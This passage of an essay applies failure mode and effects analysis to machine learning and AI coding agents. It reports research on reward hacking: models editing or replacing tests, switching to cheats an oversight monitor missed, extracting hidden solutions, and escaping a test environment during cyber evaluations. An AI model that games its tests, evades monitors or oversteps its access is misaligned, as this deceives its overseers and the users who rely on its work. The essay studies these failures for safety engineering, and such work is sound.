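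Mixture-of-experts models achieve sparsity with less computation, because they use only some of their sub-networks, called experts, for each token. In Ai2's *EMO* (2026), the model can do a given task almost as well with only 12.5 per cent of its experts as with all of them. But the model learns from data how to divide work among the experts, so the analyst again has parts with no assigned function.

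### A removable module for cheating

For the coding agent, gradient routing is the more practical choice. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried it on very similar behaviour in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-weight model, on a number puzzle. Given 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, for example, the model should answer 3 × 5 + 7. It had to return both a solution and a test, and it got the full reward if the solution passed the test. The model could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, deleting the rule that each number may be used only once, or substituting an easier puzzle.

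Ward and colleagues' monitor detected only the first kind of cheating. When they used it to penalise the model, the model stopped replacing the test but deleted the rule in about 26 per cent of its attempts. A developer relying on the monitor would have seen no cheating.

Ward and colleagues' method, GRAFT, leaves the reward alone. They added two sets of new neurons to the model, and used the monitor only to decide which set to update:

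- If the monitor detects cheating, only the "forget" set learns from the attempt.
- Otherwise, both sets learn from it.
- On separate programming tasks that don't allow these cheats, the model runs without the forget set, and only the "retain" set learns.
- After training, the developers delete the forget set.

Before the deletion, the model replaced the test in up to 38 per cent of attempts. Afterwards, cheating of every kind was close to zero, and on a version of the puzzle that doesn't allow cheating, the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When Ward and colleagues updated both sets on everything and then deleted one, the model still cheated about 22 per cent of the time, so the improvement depended on the routing. They think the model didn't learn the undetected cheats because the detected one already earned the reward.

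They also fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on recordings of coding agents, half of which showed cheating. Although they labelled only a fifth of the cheating recordings, the model did not cheat on any of 99 new tasks, even when the prompt told it to. An untrained model cheated on about 30 per cent of them. This is encouraging, but it was only one training run. An agent that cheats in 3 per cent of tasks, like the hypothetical coding agent, would also complete 99 tasks without cheating about one time in 20. Without the prompt to cheat, models trained with most of the methods they compared cheated so rarely that the results hardly distinguished the methods.

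If the company trained its coding agent this way, with a monitor that detects edits to correct tests, the FMEA could include these rows.

| Item | Function | Failure mode | Cause | System effect | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick-fix module | Take up what the agent learns from editing correct tests | Takes up only some of it | Attempts that the monitor missed also updated the rest of the agent | Agent still edits tests after the deletion; invoices come out a day short | Hidden tests on 1,000 tasks with the module deleted; read-only test files |
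| Quick-fix module | As above | Takes up honest repair skills too | Attempts without detected cheating update both sets of neurons | Agent repairs fewer programs after the deletion | Compare repair rates with and without the module |
| Quick-fix module | As above | Still present in the released agent | Company ships the wrong version | Agent edits tests often | Checksum of the released weights |

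The function cell now contains a purpose that a person chose before training, and the module can fail at it. The zinc block on a ship's steel hull is a similar part, whose job is to corrode so that the hull doesn't. If the block stays intact while the hull rusts, an engineer can record a failure without any theory of rust. The numbers are also easier to obtain than for a part found after training. If the agent edits correct tests in four of 1,000 tasks with the module deleted, the measured rate for the first row is 0.4 per cent.

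Ward and colleagues observed or expected all but the third of these failures. In some of their toy experiments, the model cheated in every attempt, which left no honest work for the retain set. A monitor that flags every test edit as cheating would also flag edits that correct faulty tests, and the company would then delete the model's ability to make those corrections along with the module.

To check that the module does only its job, the company could compare three versions of the agent: one with both sets of neurons, one with only the retain set, and one with only the quick-fix module. Ward and colleagues made the same comparison for the number puzzle. The company could also train the retain-only agent briefly on edited tests and see how quickly the habit returns, as Shilov and colleagues did for biology.

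The rest of the agent, including the original 8 billion weights, is still a single item. The company could add more modules, and in Roland and colleagues' story experiment, going from four modules to 20 left the model's general performance roughly unchanged. But each module needs labelled examples of the behaviour it is meant to absorb, so the company can only build one for a behaviour that somebody has already noticed.

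## The whole model or a training step as the unit

Most published FMEAs of machine learning do not analyze the network's interior. Some treat the whole model as one item and list the ways its output can be wrong. Others list the steps in making the model. Neither approach identifies a faulty part inside the network, but both use units whose functions can be stated in advance.

### Misclassifications as failure modes

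In 2017, Salay and two colleagues argued that every failure of a learned component is an incorrect output. In 2019, Salay, Angus and Czarnecki divided that single failure mode into kinds of misclassification. Their method, CFMEA, is a version of FMEA for classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of categories. According to *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), CFMEA identifies failure modes and levels of risk in the models that self-driving cars use to perceive the road.

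A classifier that sorts objects into pedestrians, cyclists and traffic cones can mistake each category for either of the other two, so it has six failure modes. With n categories there are n(n − 1), so the network that Schwalbe and Schels trained on 15 kinds of traffic sign has 210. The list is complete by construction, which no list of failure modes for a learned feature or a circuit could be. The severity ratings can differ, since mistaking a pedestrian for a cone is more dangerous than the reverse. The analyst can also calculate the mode ratios α in the criticality formula. If the classifier gets 40 of 2,000 pictures of pedestrians wrong, labeling 28 as cyclists and 12 as cones, the ratios are 0.7 and 0.3, which add up to one.

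A classifier can make all these mistakes while its hardware and software work perfectly, so an ISO 26262 analysis, which looks for faults in either, can miss them. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) criticises the belief that a component poses no such hazard once that analysis has rated it "QM", meaning that ordinary quality management is enough. Burton gives part of an FMEA-like table for a pedestrian detector, which lists classes of error, the model weaknesses behind them, their causes, and countermeasures for design and operation. He also recommends working backwards from the failures that engineers find during validation.

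### Mistakes that lead to a crash

A car can misclassify a distant cone a hundred times without harm. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) work out which mistakes matter. They keep the task T, such as detecting the vehicles around the car, separate from the component C that performs it. T gives the true answer for every input x, and a misperception is any output y for which

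$$y \neq T(x)$$

This meets FMEA's requirement for a function that doesn't depend on what the part does. It also still applies after retraining, because engineers can replace C with a new network and leave T unchanged.

They group misperceptions into patterns. One pattern, FN<sub>20</sub>, covers every camera frame in which the detector misses a vehicle within 20 metres. Another covers every stretch of driving in which at least 30 per cent of the frames have that fault, such as a 50-frame stretch with 16 of them. A pattern becomes hazardous in combination with a driving scenario. For example, if the car is waiting to turn left and the detector misses an oncoming vehicle for long enough, the car turns into the other vehicle's path.

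For each hazardous combination, Salay and colleagues limit the crash rate by limiting three quantities. With invented figures for the left turn:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Left turns across oncoming traffic, per million km | 2,000 |
| Share of those turns in which the detector misses the oncoming vehicle for long enough | 0.0001 |
| Share of those misses that end in a crash | 0.5 |
| Crashes per million km | 0.1 |

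This is close to the military criticality number, with the last share as β. Engineers can split the middle figure by the conditions that affect perception. If heavy rain falls during 5 per cent of the turns, and the detector misses the vehicle in 0.2 per cent of those but never in dry weather, the product is again 0.0001. Much like FMEA's rule of one failure at a time, the calculation assumes that the rest of the car works as designed.

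These figures are hard to measure in practice. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, consider it infeasible to test a component on data covering every real situation, so a false-negative rate always describes a limited set of test cases. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) describes a similar difficulty with the effects columns, because the analyst of a driverless vehicle needs a complete or at least representative set of scenes in which to trace each failure.

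Detection is also a problem. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, point out that the planner, the part of the car that makes decisions, has to treat the perception system's output as true because it has nothing to check it against. Even a flawless planner will therefore brake when the perception system reports an obstacle that isn't there, and the car behind may hit it. The perception model's own confidence is a poor way to detect such errors, since these models are often overconfident about inputs that were rare in training.

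### Speed limits and the car makers' list

The seven failure types in the AIAG/VDA handbook came from mechanical and electrical parts. Campean, Yildirim and colleagues (2024), in *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems with embedded AI*, tested whether they also fit a learned component. Their example is a component that reads speed-limit signs and passes the limit to the cruise control. Drivers of cars with this feature have complained that the car braked harshly after detecting a limit that was too low, and that it sped after missing a sign.

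Campean and colleagues treat the sign reader as a black box with two outputs. The speed limit takes one of a few fixed values, while the distance to the sign is a continuous number of metres. All seven types can apply to the distance. An overestimated distance, for example, is an exceeding function. But a speed limit is either right or wrong, so degraded function and exceeding function have no separate meaning for it. They also add an eighth type, early function, so that teams classify early signals consistently. For the speed limit, this gives the following scheme.

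| Reported limit | On time | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | No failure | Unintended or early function | Intermittent function, or no function if the delay is long |
| Wrong | Partial function | Unintended or early function | Unintended function |
| None | No function | No function | No function |

Campean and colleagues analyse the two outputs separately, since the distance can be right when the limit is wrong, and then combine the lists. The combined list covers everything the sign reader can get wrong, but some of its categories are coarse. Reading 80 as 30 and reading 30 as 80 are both partial functions, although the first causes sudden braking and the second causes speeding. An analyst would also want to list the individual misclassifications. They validated the scheme by working through this one example on paper, so they have no evidence yet that teams who use it find more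 failures.

### A model as one step in a hospital's work

An FMEA can also cover the people who use a model's output. In *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022) analyse a hospital process in which a model marks tumours on a scan and physicians decide on the treatment. They rate three causes of a faulty prediction:

| Cause | O | S | D | RPN |
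|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Model is not robust | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
| Input of the wrong kind | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |

The second row has the worst possible detection rating because a model that passes ordinary tests can fail without warning. Mercolli and colleagues trained a network to outline the liver on CT scans, and it did well on scans outside its training data. They then altered a scan so slightly that a person would hardly notice, and the outline became clearly worse.

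Their remedy leaves the model unchanged. A fault tree, which traces an accident back to the combinations of events that could cause it, shows that a wrong prescription requires both a faulty output and physicians who fail to notice it. The hospital can therefore lower D in a second round of the FMEA by making sure that physicians catch the errors. If D fell from 10 to 3, the RPN would fall from 240 to 72. Mercolli and colleagues warn against reusing their ratings and say that such ratings are often subjective even in real hospitals. Their approach also depends on physicians being able to judge the output against the scan. Someone reviewing the coding agent's changes can likewise judge a short edit, but a long one is harder to judge.

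### Four levels of AI failure

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, propose an AI-FMEA that also covers agents. They argue that the required function of an agent includes more than a correct output. An agent that reaches the right answer through unsafe commands has failed, and one that stops and asks for help when it lacks evidence has succeeded. They sort failures into four levels:

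1. Technical components, such as a wrong prediction, an unsound chain of reasoning or a broken tool.
2. The operational loop, in which the agent chooses a tool, acts and checks the result. Here it might skip a check or retry without limit.
3. Conduct, meaning actions that break rules on authorisation, honesty, privacy or safety.
4. Networks of agents and their governance, where one agent's error can spread to others or nobody is supervising properly.

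One incident can span all four levels. Pan and colleagues describe cyber evaluations in which an agent found a way out of its test environment (level 1), kept going past the intended limits (level 2), affected real systems without permission (level 3) and exposed weak oversight (level 4).

Their summary table lists 12 failure modes, each with its level, typical causes, warning signs and controls. The coding agent's test editing fits the row for unsafe actions, whose causes include excessive permissions and whose controls include giving the agent only the access it needs. Here that means making the test files read-only. But the test editing could equally go under unsound reasoning, whose causes include ignored constraints. The table has no item or function column to decide between the two rows, and the level describes only the kind of failure. The table also has no ratings.

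Pan and colleagues suggest stating an agent's function in a standard operating procedure, like one given to a junior employee, and enforcing it with permissions that the agent cannot change. The coding agent's procedure might let it edit program files, forbid it to change tests without approval and require it to run the tests before finishing. Somebody writes these rules before the agent acts, and each rule suggests at least one failure mode.

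An analyst can also measure a whole system's failure rate if there is a record of how much people used it. For self-driving cars, Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements, in which a car on a public road left autonomous mode, and divided them by the miles driven. They could not distinguish Waymo's apparent decline of about 2 per cent a month from zero after allowing for the month-to-month variation in its disengagements, which was about twice what the simplest statistical model assumes. For agents, the equivalent of miles would be hours of work or commands issued, which developers rarely publish alongside incidents.

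Rating severity is harder, because one failure mode can have very different consequences. Pan and colleagues measure risk as the probability of a violation times its average severity. Suppose the coding agent edits tests in 30 of 1,000 tasks. In 29 of them the edit costs the company £100, and in one it costs £100,000. The risk is about £103 per task, and almost all of it comes from the £100,000 edit, which a severity rating based on a typical case would miss.

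### Why nobody can list an agent's mistakes

A classifier's mistakes can be listed in full because each input has one right answer and the possible answers are fixed in advance. Failures can also be listed for an output with endless possible values. For the distance to a speed-limit sign, the analyst only has to ask whether the output is too high, too low, too early, too late or missing.

An agent's task has no single correct output T(x) from which to measure an error, since two good repairs of the same program may have almost no lines in common. Many outputs are also actions, whose effects depend on which files, accounts and people the agent can reach. Molloy and McDermid use three prompts to find hazards: a function missing when needed (omission), provided when not needed (commission), or provided wrongly. For an automatic brake, commission means braking for no reason. For an agent with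 access to a company's computers, it could mean editing a test, deleting a backup or emailing a customer. The prompt covers all of these but doesn't help an analyst think of them.

The operating procedure doesn't close the gap. Suppose the coding agent obeys every rule but adds a line to the date program that returns 366 whenever the two dates are 1 January 2024 and 1 January 2025. The test passes without any change to the test file, but other invoices that span a leap day are still one day short. The company can forbid special cases like this only after somebody has thought of them.

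### The eleven steps of the ML FMEA

Instead of analysing what a model does, an analyst can analyse how people make it. In *Introducing The ML FMEA* (2025), Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, mostly from the self-driving company Torc Robotics, apply a process FMEA to machine learning. They divide the work into 11 steps and phrase each as a function, so that "Validate data" is both the name of the step and what it is supposed to do. They give several potential failures for each step. These are samples, shortened:

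| Step | Potential failure | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | The request leaves out data that the model needs | Define the problem clearly and match the request to it |
| 2. Collect data | The data do not match the intent of the request | Automate collection and monitor it |
| 3. Ingest data | A security breach exposes sensitive data | Encryption, access controls and audit logs |
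| 4. Validate data | Corrupt records reach training | Check every record against a required format |
| 5. Preprocess data | Wrong scaling distorts relationships in the data | Automate the preparation of input features |
| 6. Train model | The model fits its training data too closely | Test it on different subsets of the data |
| 7. Tune model | Irrelevant inputs make the model too complex | Rank the inputs and remove the useless ones |
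| 8. Analyse model | The team relies on a single measure | Use a range of measures |
| 9. Deploy model | The team has no way to undo a bad release | Keep a known earlier version to return to |
| 10. Validate model | The test data derive from the training data | Collect an independent test set |
| 11. Analyse model feedback | Performance drifts without anyone noticing | Monitor for drift, with safety indicators |

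To find failure modes, the analyst applies guide words such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little" to each step. The ratings work as in any process FMEA. Schmitt and colleagues say that machine-learning engineers already know most of the mitigations but tend to use them only after performance has dropped. They see the table as both a checklist to use beforehand and a record to consult when a deployed model fails.

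According to Schmitt and colleagues, ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, lists FMEA "at the process level" among its methods. They read the report as recommending an FMEA for training that takes place before deployment. ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, requires analyses showing that developers applied rigorous engineering and best practice throughout the machine-learning process. Schmitt and colleagues add that neither document prescribes a particular technique, and they offer the ML FMEA to fill that gap.

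The method is still a proposal, and Schmitt and colleagues leave a proof of concept to future work. They write that the ML FMEA should be one part of a wider safety case. Some of the pairings need attention. For a wrongly chosen algorithm, they suggest automated tuning of the training settings, which could improve the wrong algorithm's settings without replacing it. They also describe "poor handling of missing values" as a failure in the text but as a cause in the worksheet.

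More importantly, their worksheet replaces the usual column for the effects of a failure with one for its causes in the machine-learning process. Another column still records the effect on the larger system or the customer, but no column between the two records what the faulty step does to the model.

### Rows for training the coding agent

The 11 steps suit a model that learns from collected data. The coding agent also learns from rewards, so its FMEA needs steps for writing the reward, collecting tasks and grading outputs. The ratings below are made up to show how the rows work, and they assume the company hasn't yet added the controls.

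| Step and function | Failure mode | Possible system effect | Controls to add | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the reward: give real repairs a higher score than anything else | Full marks whenever the tests pass | Agent edits tests; invoices come out a day short | Read-only test files; hidden tests | 7 | 6 | 7 | 294 |
| Collect tasks: supply faulty programs with correct tests, like those customers send | Some tests expect a wrong result | Agent breaks a correct program to satisfy a wrong test | People check a sample of the tests | 7 | 5 | 5 | 175 |
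| Collect tasks: as above | Hardly any tasks involve dates | Agent repairs date programs badly | Compare the tasks with customers' requests | 5 | 4 | 3 | 60 |
| Grade outputs: apply the reward rule exactly as written | A crashed test run counts as a pass | Agent writes programs that crash the tests | Give the grader attempts that should fail | 7 | 3 | 4 | 84 |

In the first attempt at a row for test editing, the item and function cells were blank and the reward appeared only as a cause. In this row, the reward rule is the item. The company can write down its function, which it failed to perform when it gave the edited test a score of 1. If read-only test files lowered O from 6 to 2, the RPN would fall to 98. If hidden tests also lowered D from 7 to 3, it would fall to 42.

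Stating the functions also helps the company find the fault. Suppose the rule requires the original tests to pass, but the grader runs the agent's edited copies. The agent still gets a reward of 1, but the grading is at fault. If the rule required only that the tests pass, the same grader would be working correctly and the rule would be at fault.

Occurrence is the weakest of the ratings because the company writes a reward only once for each training run, whereas factory workers may repeat a step thousands of times a day and count the mistakes. Mercolli and colleagues' scale gives the top rating to failures that occur more than 5 per cent of the time. Even if the company had written 20 rewards without a fault, the true rate could still be as high as 14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The O of 6 is therefore an opinion about the people who write rewards.

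### From the step to the finished model

People designed these steps, so a process FMEA meets several of the five requirements easily. Each step has a boundary and a stated function, and guide words keep the list of failure modes manageable. The steps are also stable. Retraining can rearrange the inside of a network, but it repeats the same steps, so the worksheet remains useful when the weights change. An analyst also learns what to repair, such as a reward rule the company can rewrite or a bad test it can discard.

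A training step lacks traceable effects. An inspector can look at a weld and see whether the welder did the job properly, but nobody can look at a trained agent and find where the reward rule ended up. The same fault in the same step can have different results. In Schreiber and Goldstein's replications, whether a model became broadly misaligned sometimes depended on the random seed. Improving a step can also move a failure elsewhere. When Ward and colleagues penalised the cheating their monitor could detect, their model switched to cheating the monitor couldn't detect.

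The company could trace some effects by experiment, as engineers do when they inject faults into hardware. It would train one agent with the flawed reward and another with a corrected one, keep everything else the same, and compare them on the same tasks. To allow for chance, it would have to repeat this with several seeds. The cost would lead it to use small models, but these might not show the problem. Schreiber and Goldstein, for example, found emergent misalignment consistently only in very large models.

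Training can also go wrong when every step succeeds. If the reward rule, tasks and grader are all sound but the test files are read-only throughout training, the agent never gets a chance to learn that it shouldn't edit tests. If a customer later gives it write access to a whole project, it may edit a test, and the company could check every row of the process FMEA without finding a fault. Some of the last steps in the ML FMEA, such as testing under real conditions and monitoring for drift, might catch the edit. But these steps check the whole agent, and somebody first has to decide which failures to look for.

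## Using lists of alignment failures in place of units

An analyst can decide which failures to look for by finding out what has gone wrong for other people. Hardware engineers routinely look up a part in a handbook that gives its usual failure modes and how common each one is. AI researchers have also compiled lists of failures. If an analyst could use those lists as engineers use the handbooks, the empty item cell might matter less.

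### Handbooks for parts

*MIL-HDBK-338B* (1998), the American military's handbook on reliable electronics, has a seven-page table of failure modes. This is its entry for a relay:

| Failure mode | Share of failures (α) |
|---|---|
| Fails to trip | 0.55 |
| Spurious trip | 0.26 |
| Short | 0.19 |

The shares are the mode ratios α from the criticality formula. If a relay fails twice per million hours (an invented rate), the analyst can expect 1.10 failures to trip, 0.52 spurious trips and 0.38 short circuits over a million hours.

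The table draws on the Reliability Analysis Center's *Failure Mode/Mechanism Distributions* (1991), which combines repair records, failure analyses and published data from about 50 sources. The fourth handbook in that series, Quanterion Solutions' *Failure Mode/Mechanism Distributions 2016* (2015), contains more than 990,000 new records.

The shares are less precise than they look. Quanterion's entry for actuators, the devices that move things such as valves, counts 33 failures, seven of them spurious changes of position. The handbook gives this mode a normalised share of 43.8 per cent, or seven of the remaining 16, because the compilers first excluded 17 failures that were unexplained, rare, or due to misuse or poor workmanship. The shares add up to one partly because of such exclusions. For rectifier diodes, open circuits make up 9.5 per cent of failures in the Reliability Analysis Center's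 data but 29 per cent in the military table, probably because the centre's engineers had adjusted some figures "subjectively" for use in FMECA.

The handbooks are still useful. A technician who opens a broken device can tell that it is a relay, and relays fail in the same few ways because they all have contacts and coils. Enough relays are in service for somebody to count the failures. Quanterion Solutions warns that the share of failures in each mode varies with a part's age, quality and surroundings, but an engineer can at least ask how a particular relay differs from the average one.

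The handbooks also mix failure modes with the physical processes behind them. The entry for an electrical transformer may list both "shorted", which is a mode, and "insulation failure", which is a mechanism. An engineer who knows that the insulation failures led to shorts can add the two shares of failures together. Otherwise, the engineer can delete the mechanism and rescale the remaining shares. Both corrections require knowing how a transformer works.

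The military table has eight kinds of capacitor but only one row for software. In that row, design changes account for 46 per cent of failures, design errors for 41, user errors for 7 and documentation errors for 6. These are all causes, so an analyst learns nothing from them about what the software would do wrong.

### Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization

The best-known list of alignment failures is a collection of specification-gaming examples that Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind started in 2018. It had about 60 entries by 2020, when Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues described it in *Specification gaming*. In one, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot turned the red block upside down instead. In another, OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting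 targets along the course. The agent circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly while crashing and catching fire, and scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

For each example, the collection records the intended goal, the behaviour and the misspecified goal. These correspond closely to the function, failure mode and cause in an FMEA, so the collection is closer to an FMEA worksheet than most lists of AI failures are. But the functions belong to whole agents, and the entries are anecdotes, with no count of the trained agents that did not cheat.

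Goal misgeneralization can produce the same behaviour from a correct training signal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a game-playing agent to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end.

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind give an example with a clearer cause. Their agent gained a point for each apple it collected and lost one when a monster attacked it. It could also collect shields, each of which destroyed one attacking monster. They trained the agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. Later in the long episodes the monsters were gone, but the agent kept collecting shields, although they had never earned it a point. It collected fewer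 apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes.

If training rewarded the coding agent for editing tests, the edits are specification gaming, and the company should fix the reward. If the test files were read-only throughout training, an edit after deployment looks more like goal misgeneralization, and the company should add training tasks in which editing a test is possible but wrong. The edit is the same in both cases, so the two terms belong mainly in the cause column.

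### Taxonomies of AI failures

Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard (2019) tried to cover a wider range of failures in one scheme. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* lists 11 attacks on machine-learning systems and six failures that happen without an attacker: reward hacking, side effects, distributional shifts, natural adversarial examples, common corruptions and incomplete testing. The researchers wanted engineers, lawyers and policymakers to have common terms, and they warn that the list may not be complete.

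A more recent survey by Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, gives 12 examples under five headings, from unsafe tool use to accountability gaps. They rate five as critical and seven as high, but call these ratings illustrative. Both schemes come from reading the literature, so neither is based on failure counts.

Three groups have instead worked from records of agents failing:

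| Taxonomy | Evidence | Kinds of failure | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAST, by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* | 150 recorded runs of systems with several agents | 14 | κ = 0.88 |
| Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* | 385 faults sampled from 13,602 issues and pull requests | 34 | Two researchers settled disagreements after every 25 faults |
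| Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* | 397 failures from the literature and 1,196 from GitHub | 65 | κ = 0.72 for the literature, 0.65 for GitHub |

(The Shah of the second row is Mehil Shah, who did not work on the DeepMind paper.) Cohen's kappa, κ, measures how often two people put an item in the same category, after allowing for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

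Here p<sub>o</sub> is the share of items on which two people agree, and p<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they label 100 failures and agree on 70, and chance would produce 15 matches, κ is 0.55 divided by 0.85, or about 0.65.

That is respectable for 65 categories, but Li and colleagues got only 0.3 to 0.4 in a pilot, largely because the boundaries between categories were unclear, and then rewrote the rules. Shah and colleagues report values of 0.83 and 0.86 for agreement on which software projects to include and how to sort them, which an analyst could easily mistake for agreement about faults. The strongest support for their scheme is a survey in which 83.8 per cent of 145 practitioners said it covered the faults they had met.

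*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter list of ten agent failure modes to diagnose failures automatically. The list includes repeating a step for no reason, stopping too early and calling a tool incorrectly.

### Causes, modes and effects in one list

An analyst who wants to copy entries from these lists into a worksheet first has to decide which column each one belongs in.

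| Entry | Source | What it describes | FMEA column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Siva Kumar and colleagues | Unintended behaviour due to a mismatch between the stated and true reward | Failure mode and cause together |
| Side effects | Siva Kumar and colleagues | Disruption around the system | Effect |
| Incomplete testing | Siva Kumar and colleagues | A check nobody made | Controls |
| Data schema mismatch | Shah and colleagues | Data in a form that the next program can't read | Cause |
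| External API or tool failure | Li and colleagues | Something outside the agent breaks | Failure mode of a different item |
| Step loop | Bi and colleagues | The agent repeats earlier steps without reason | Failure mode |
| Accountability gap | Syed and colleagues | Nobody is clearly liable after an agent causes harm | None |

The entries aren't mutually exclusive, unlike a relay's three failure modes. One incident could involve reward hacking that went undetected because testing was incomplete, and side effects for which nobody is liable. It would count under four headings, so an analyst couldn't turn such counts into shares that add up to one.

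Shah and colleagues avoid much of this by keeping fault types, symptoms and root causes in separate lists. They look for combinations that often occur together, such as failed logins with a fragile method of renewing credentials. Theirs is the closest of the taxonomies to an FMEA, and it also links faults to parts of the software around the model. However, their sample consists of closed issues with merged fixes. A developer can merge a fix for a date conversion error, but behavior that the model learned in training has no line of code to correct, so it is less likely to appear in the sample.

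The transformer handbook entry also mixed modes and causes, but an engineer could separate them by knowing how transformers work. With alignment failures, nobody can say with similar confidence which process inside the network led to which behaviour.

### The edited test on each list

The coding agent changes a correct test so that a faulty program passes. The lists classify this as follows:

| List | Closest entry | What the choice depends on |
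|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's collection | A new example of specification gaming | Whether training rewarded such edits |
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | Reward hacking; also side effects or incomplete testing | Whether the analyst has the reward, the damage or the missed check in mind |
| Syed and colleagues | Specification gaming, with the example of marking a task complete without solving it | Whether the training signal was at fault |
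| MAST | Disobeying the task specification, or incorrect verification | Whether the company told the agent to leave the tests alone |
| Li and colleagues | A constraint-modelling failure, in training or in execution | Whether there is evidence from training |
| Bi and colleagues | Instruction unfollowing, or nothing | Whether there was an instruction to break |

The last two rows need some explanation. Li and colleagues record the stage of the work at which each failure arose. They choose the stage where the defect entered if there is evidence of it, and otherwise the stage where it first showed. An analyst with the company's training records would therefore put the edited test under training, while an outside analyst would put it under execution.

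The ten-item list of Bi and colleagues has no obvious place for an edit that broke no instruction. The agent's action matches its reasoning, it calls its tools correctly, and it stops once the tests pass. Bi and colleagues cite research on reward hacking, but their list covers the ways an agent fails to finish its work, and this agent finished by that measure.

### Prompts for an analyst

The lists are most useful for suggesting questions. An analyst can take an entry such as "step loop" and ask how it could arise in the company's own system, much as analysts apply guide words in a process FMEA.

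| Entry | Question | Row it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Goal misgeneralization | What is always true in training but not in customers' projects? | Task collection supplies no tasks in which the agent could edit a test but shouldn't |
| Step loop | What happens if the tests keep failing? | The retry limit doesn't stop the agent |
| External API or tool failure | What if the program that runs the tests is unavailable? | The test runner returns nothing, and the agent reads this as a pass |
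| Side effects | What else can the agent change during a repair? | The file permissions let it write outside the project |

People designed the item in each of these rows (a training step, a retry limit, a test runner and a set of permissions), so the analyst knows what each one is for and can recognise when it fails. The lists of agent failures therefore help most with the equipment and procedures around the network.

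Applying all 65 of Li and colleagues' types to all 11 steps of the ML FMEA would raise 715 questions, or 65 per step, whereas the Reliability Analysis Center considered more than seven failure modes per part impractical. The choice of list also matters, because planning failures make up 8.1 per cent of the failures that Li and colleagues took from the literature but 0.7 per cent of those from GitHub. A team that worked only from academic papers would therefore give planning failures more attention than one that worked only from GitHub.

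There is little evidence that lists improve an analysis. Microsoft added its taxonomy to its software development procedures and now asks its engineers to check machine-learning systems for the threats it lists before release. That shows the company found the taxonomy workable, but nobody compared engineers who had it with engineers who didn't.

### Rating occurrence

An analyst can't estimate occurrence from the frequencies in the taxonomies the way an engineer uses the shares for a relay. In Li and colleagues' study, failures of external tools make up 26.3 per cent of the GitHub sample but 2.8 per cent of the literature sample. They attribute such differences partly to what each source makes visible, and say the figures don't measure how often the failures happen in use. Someone whose tool crashes has a reason to file a report, but may have no reason to check an edited test that passes.

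Even a perfect count of reports wouldn't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without trouble. The company can measure a rate by running its own agent on a known number of tasks, but it then has to decide what counts as a failure, and that decision can change the result greatly.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran into this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes people) that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the number of coding tasks at more than 100. The model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR (2026) gives three estimates:

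| How METR scores a cheating attempt | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. METR considers none of the estimates a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts gives the widest interval, because the model cheated on several of the long tasks that provide the most information.

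These are time horizons, whereas an occurrence rating needs a rate, but calculating a rate involves the same choice. Suppose the coding agent attempts 100 tasks, repairs 60 programs properly, edits the tests in 25 and gives up on 15. Its failure rate is 40 per cent if the test edits count as failures, 15 per cent if they count as successes, and 20 per cent if the analyst leaves them out, since 15 of the remaining 75 tasks failed. A relay that doesn't trip when it should has failed, so the analyst has no such choice to make. For the agent, FMEA settles the question once the function cell is filled in. If the function is to repair faulty code, the rate is 40 per cent, and test edits account for 25 of the 40 failures. If it is to make the tests pass, the rate is 15 per cent.

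The rate also applies to only one model. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate recorded for any publicly tested model, so a prediction based on any earlier public model's rate would have been too low. A handbook can average over thousands of relays because next year's relays will resemble this year's, but an average of several models' cheating rates might describe none of them.

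### Rating detection

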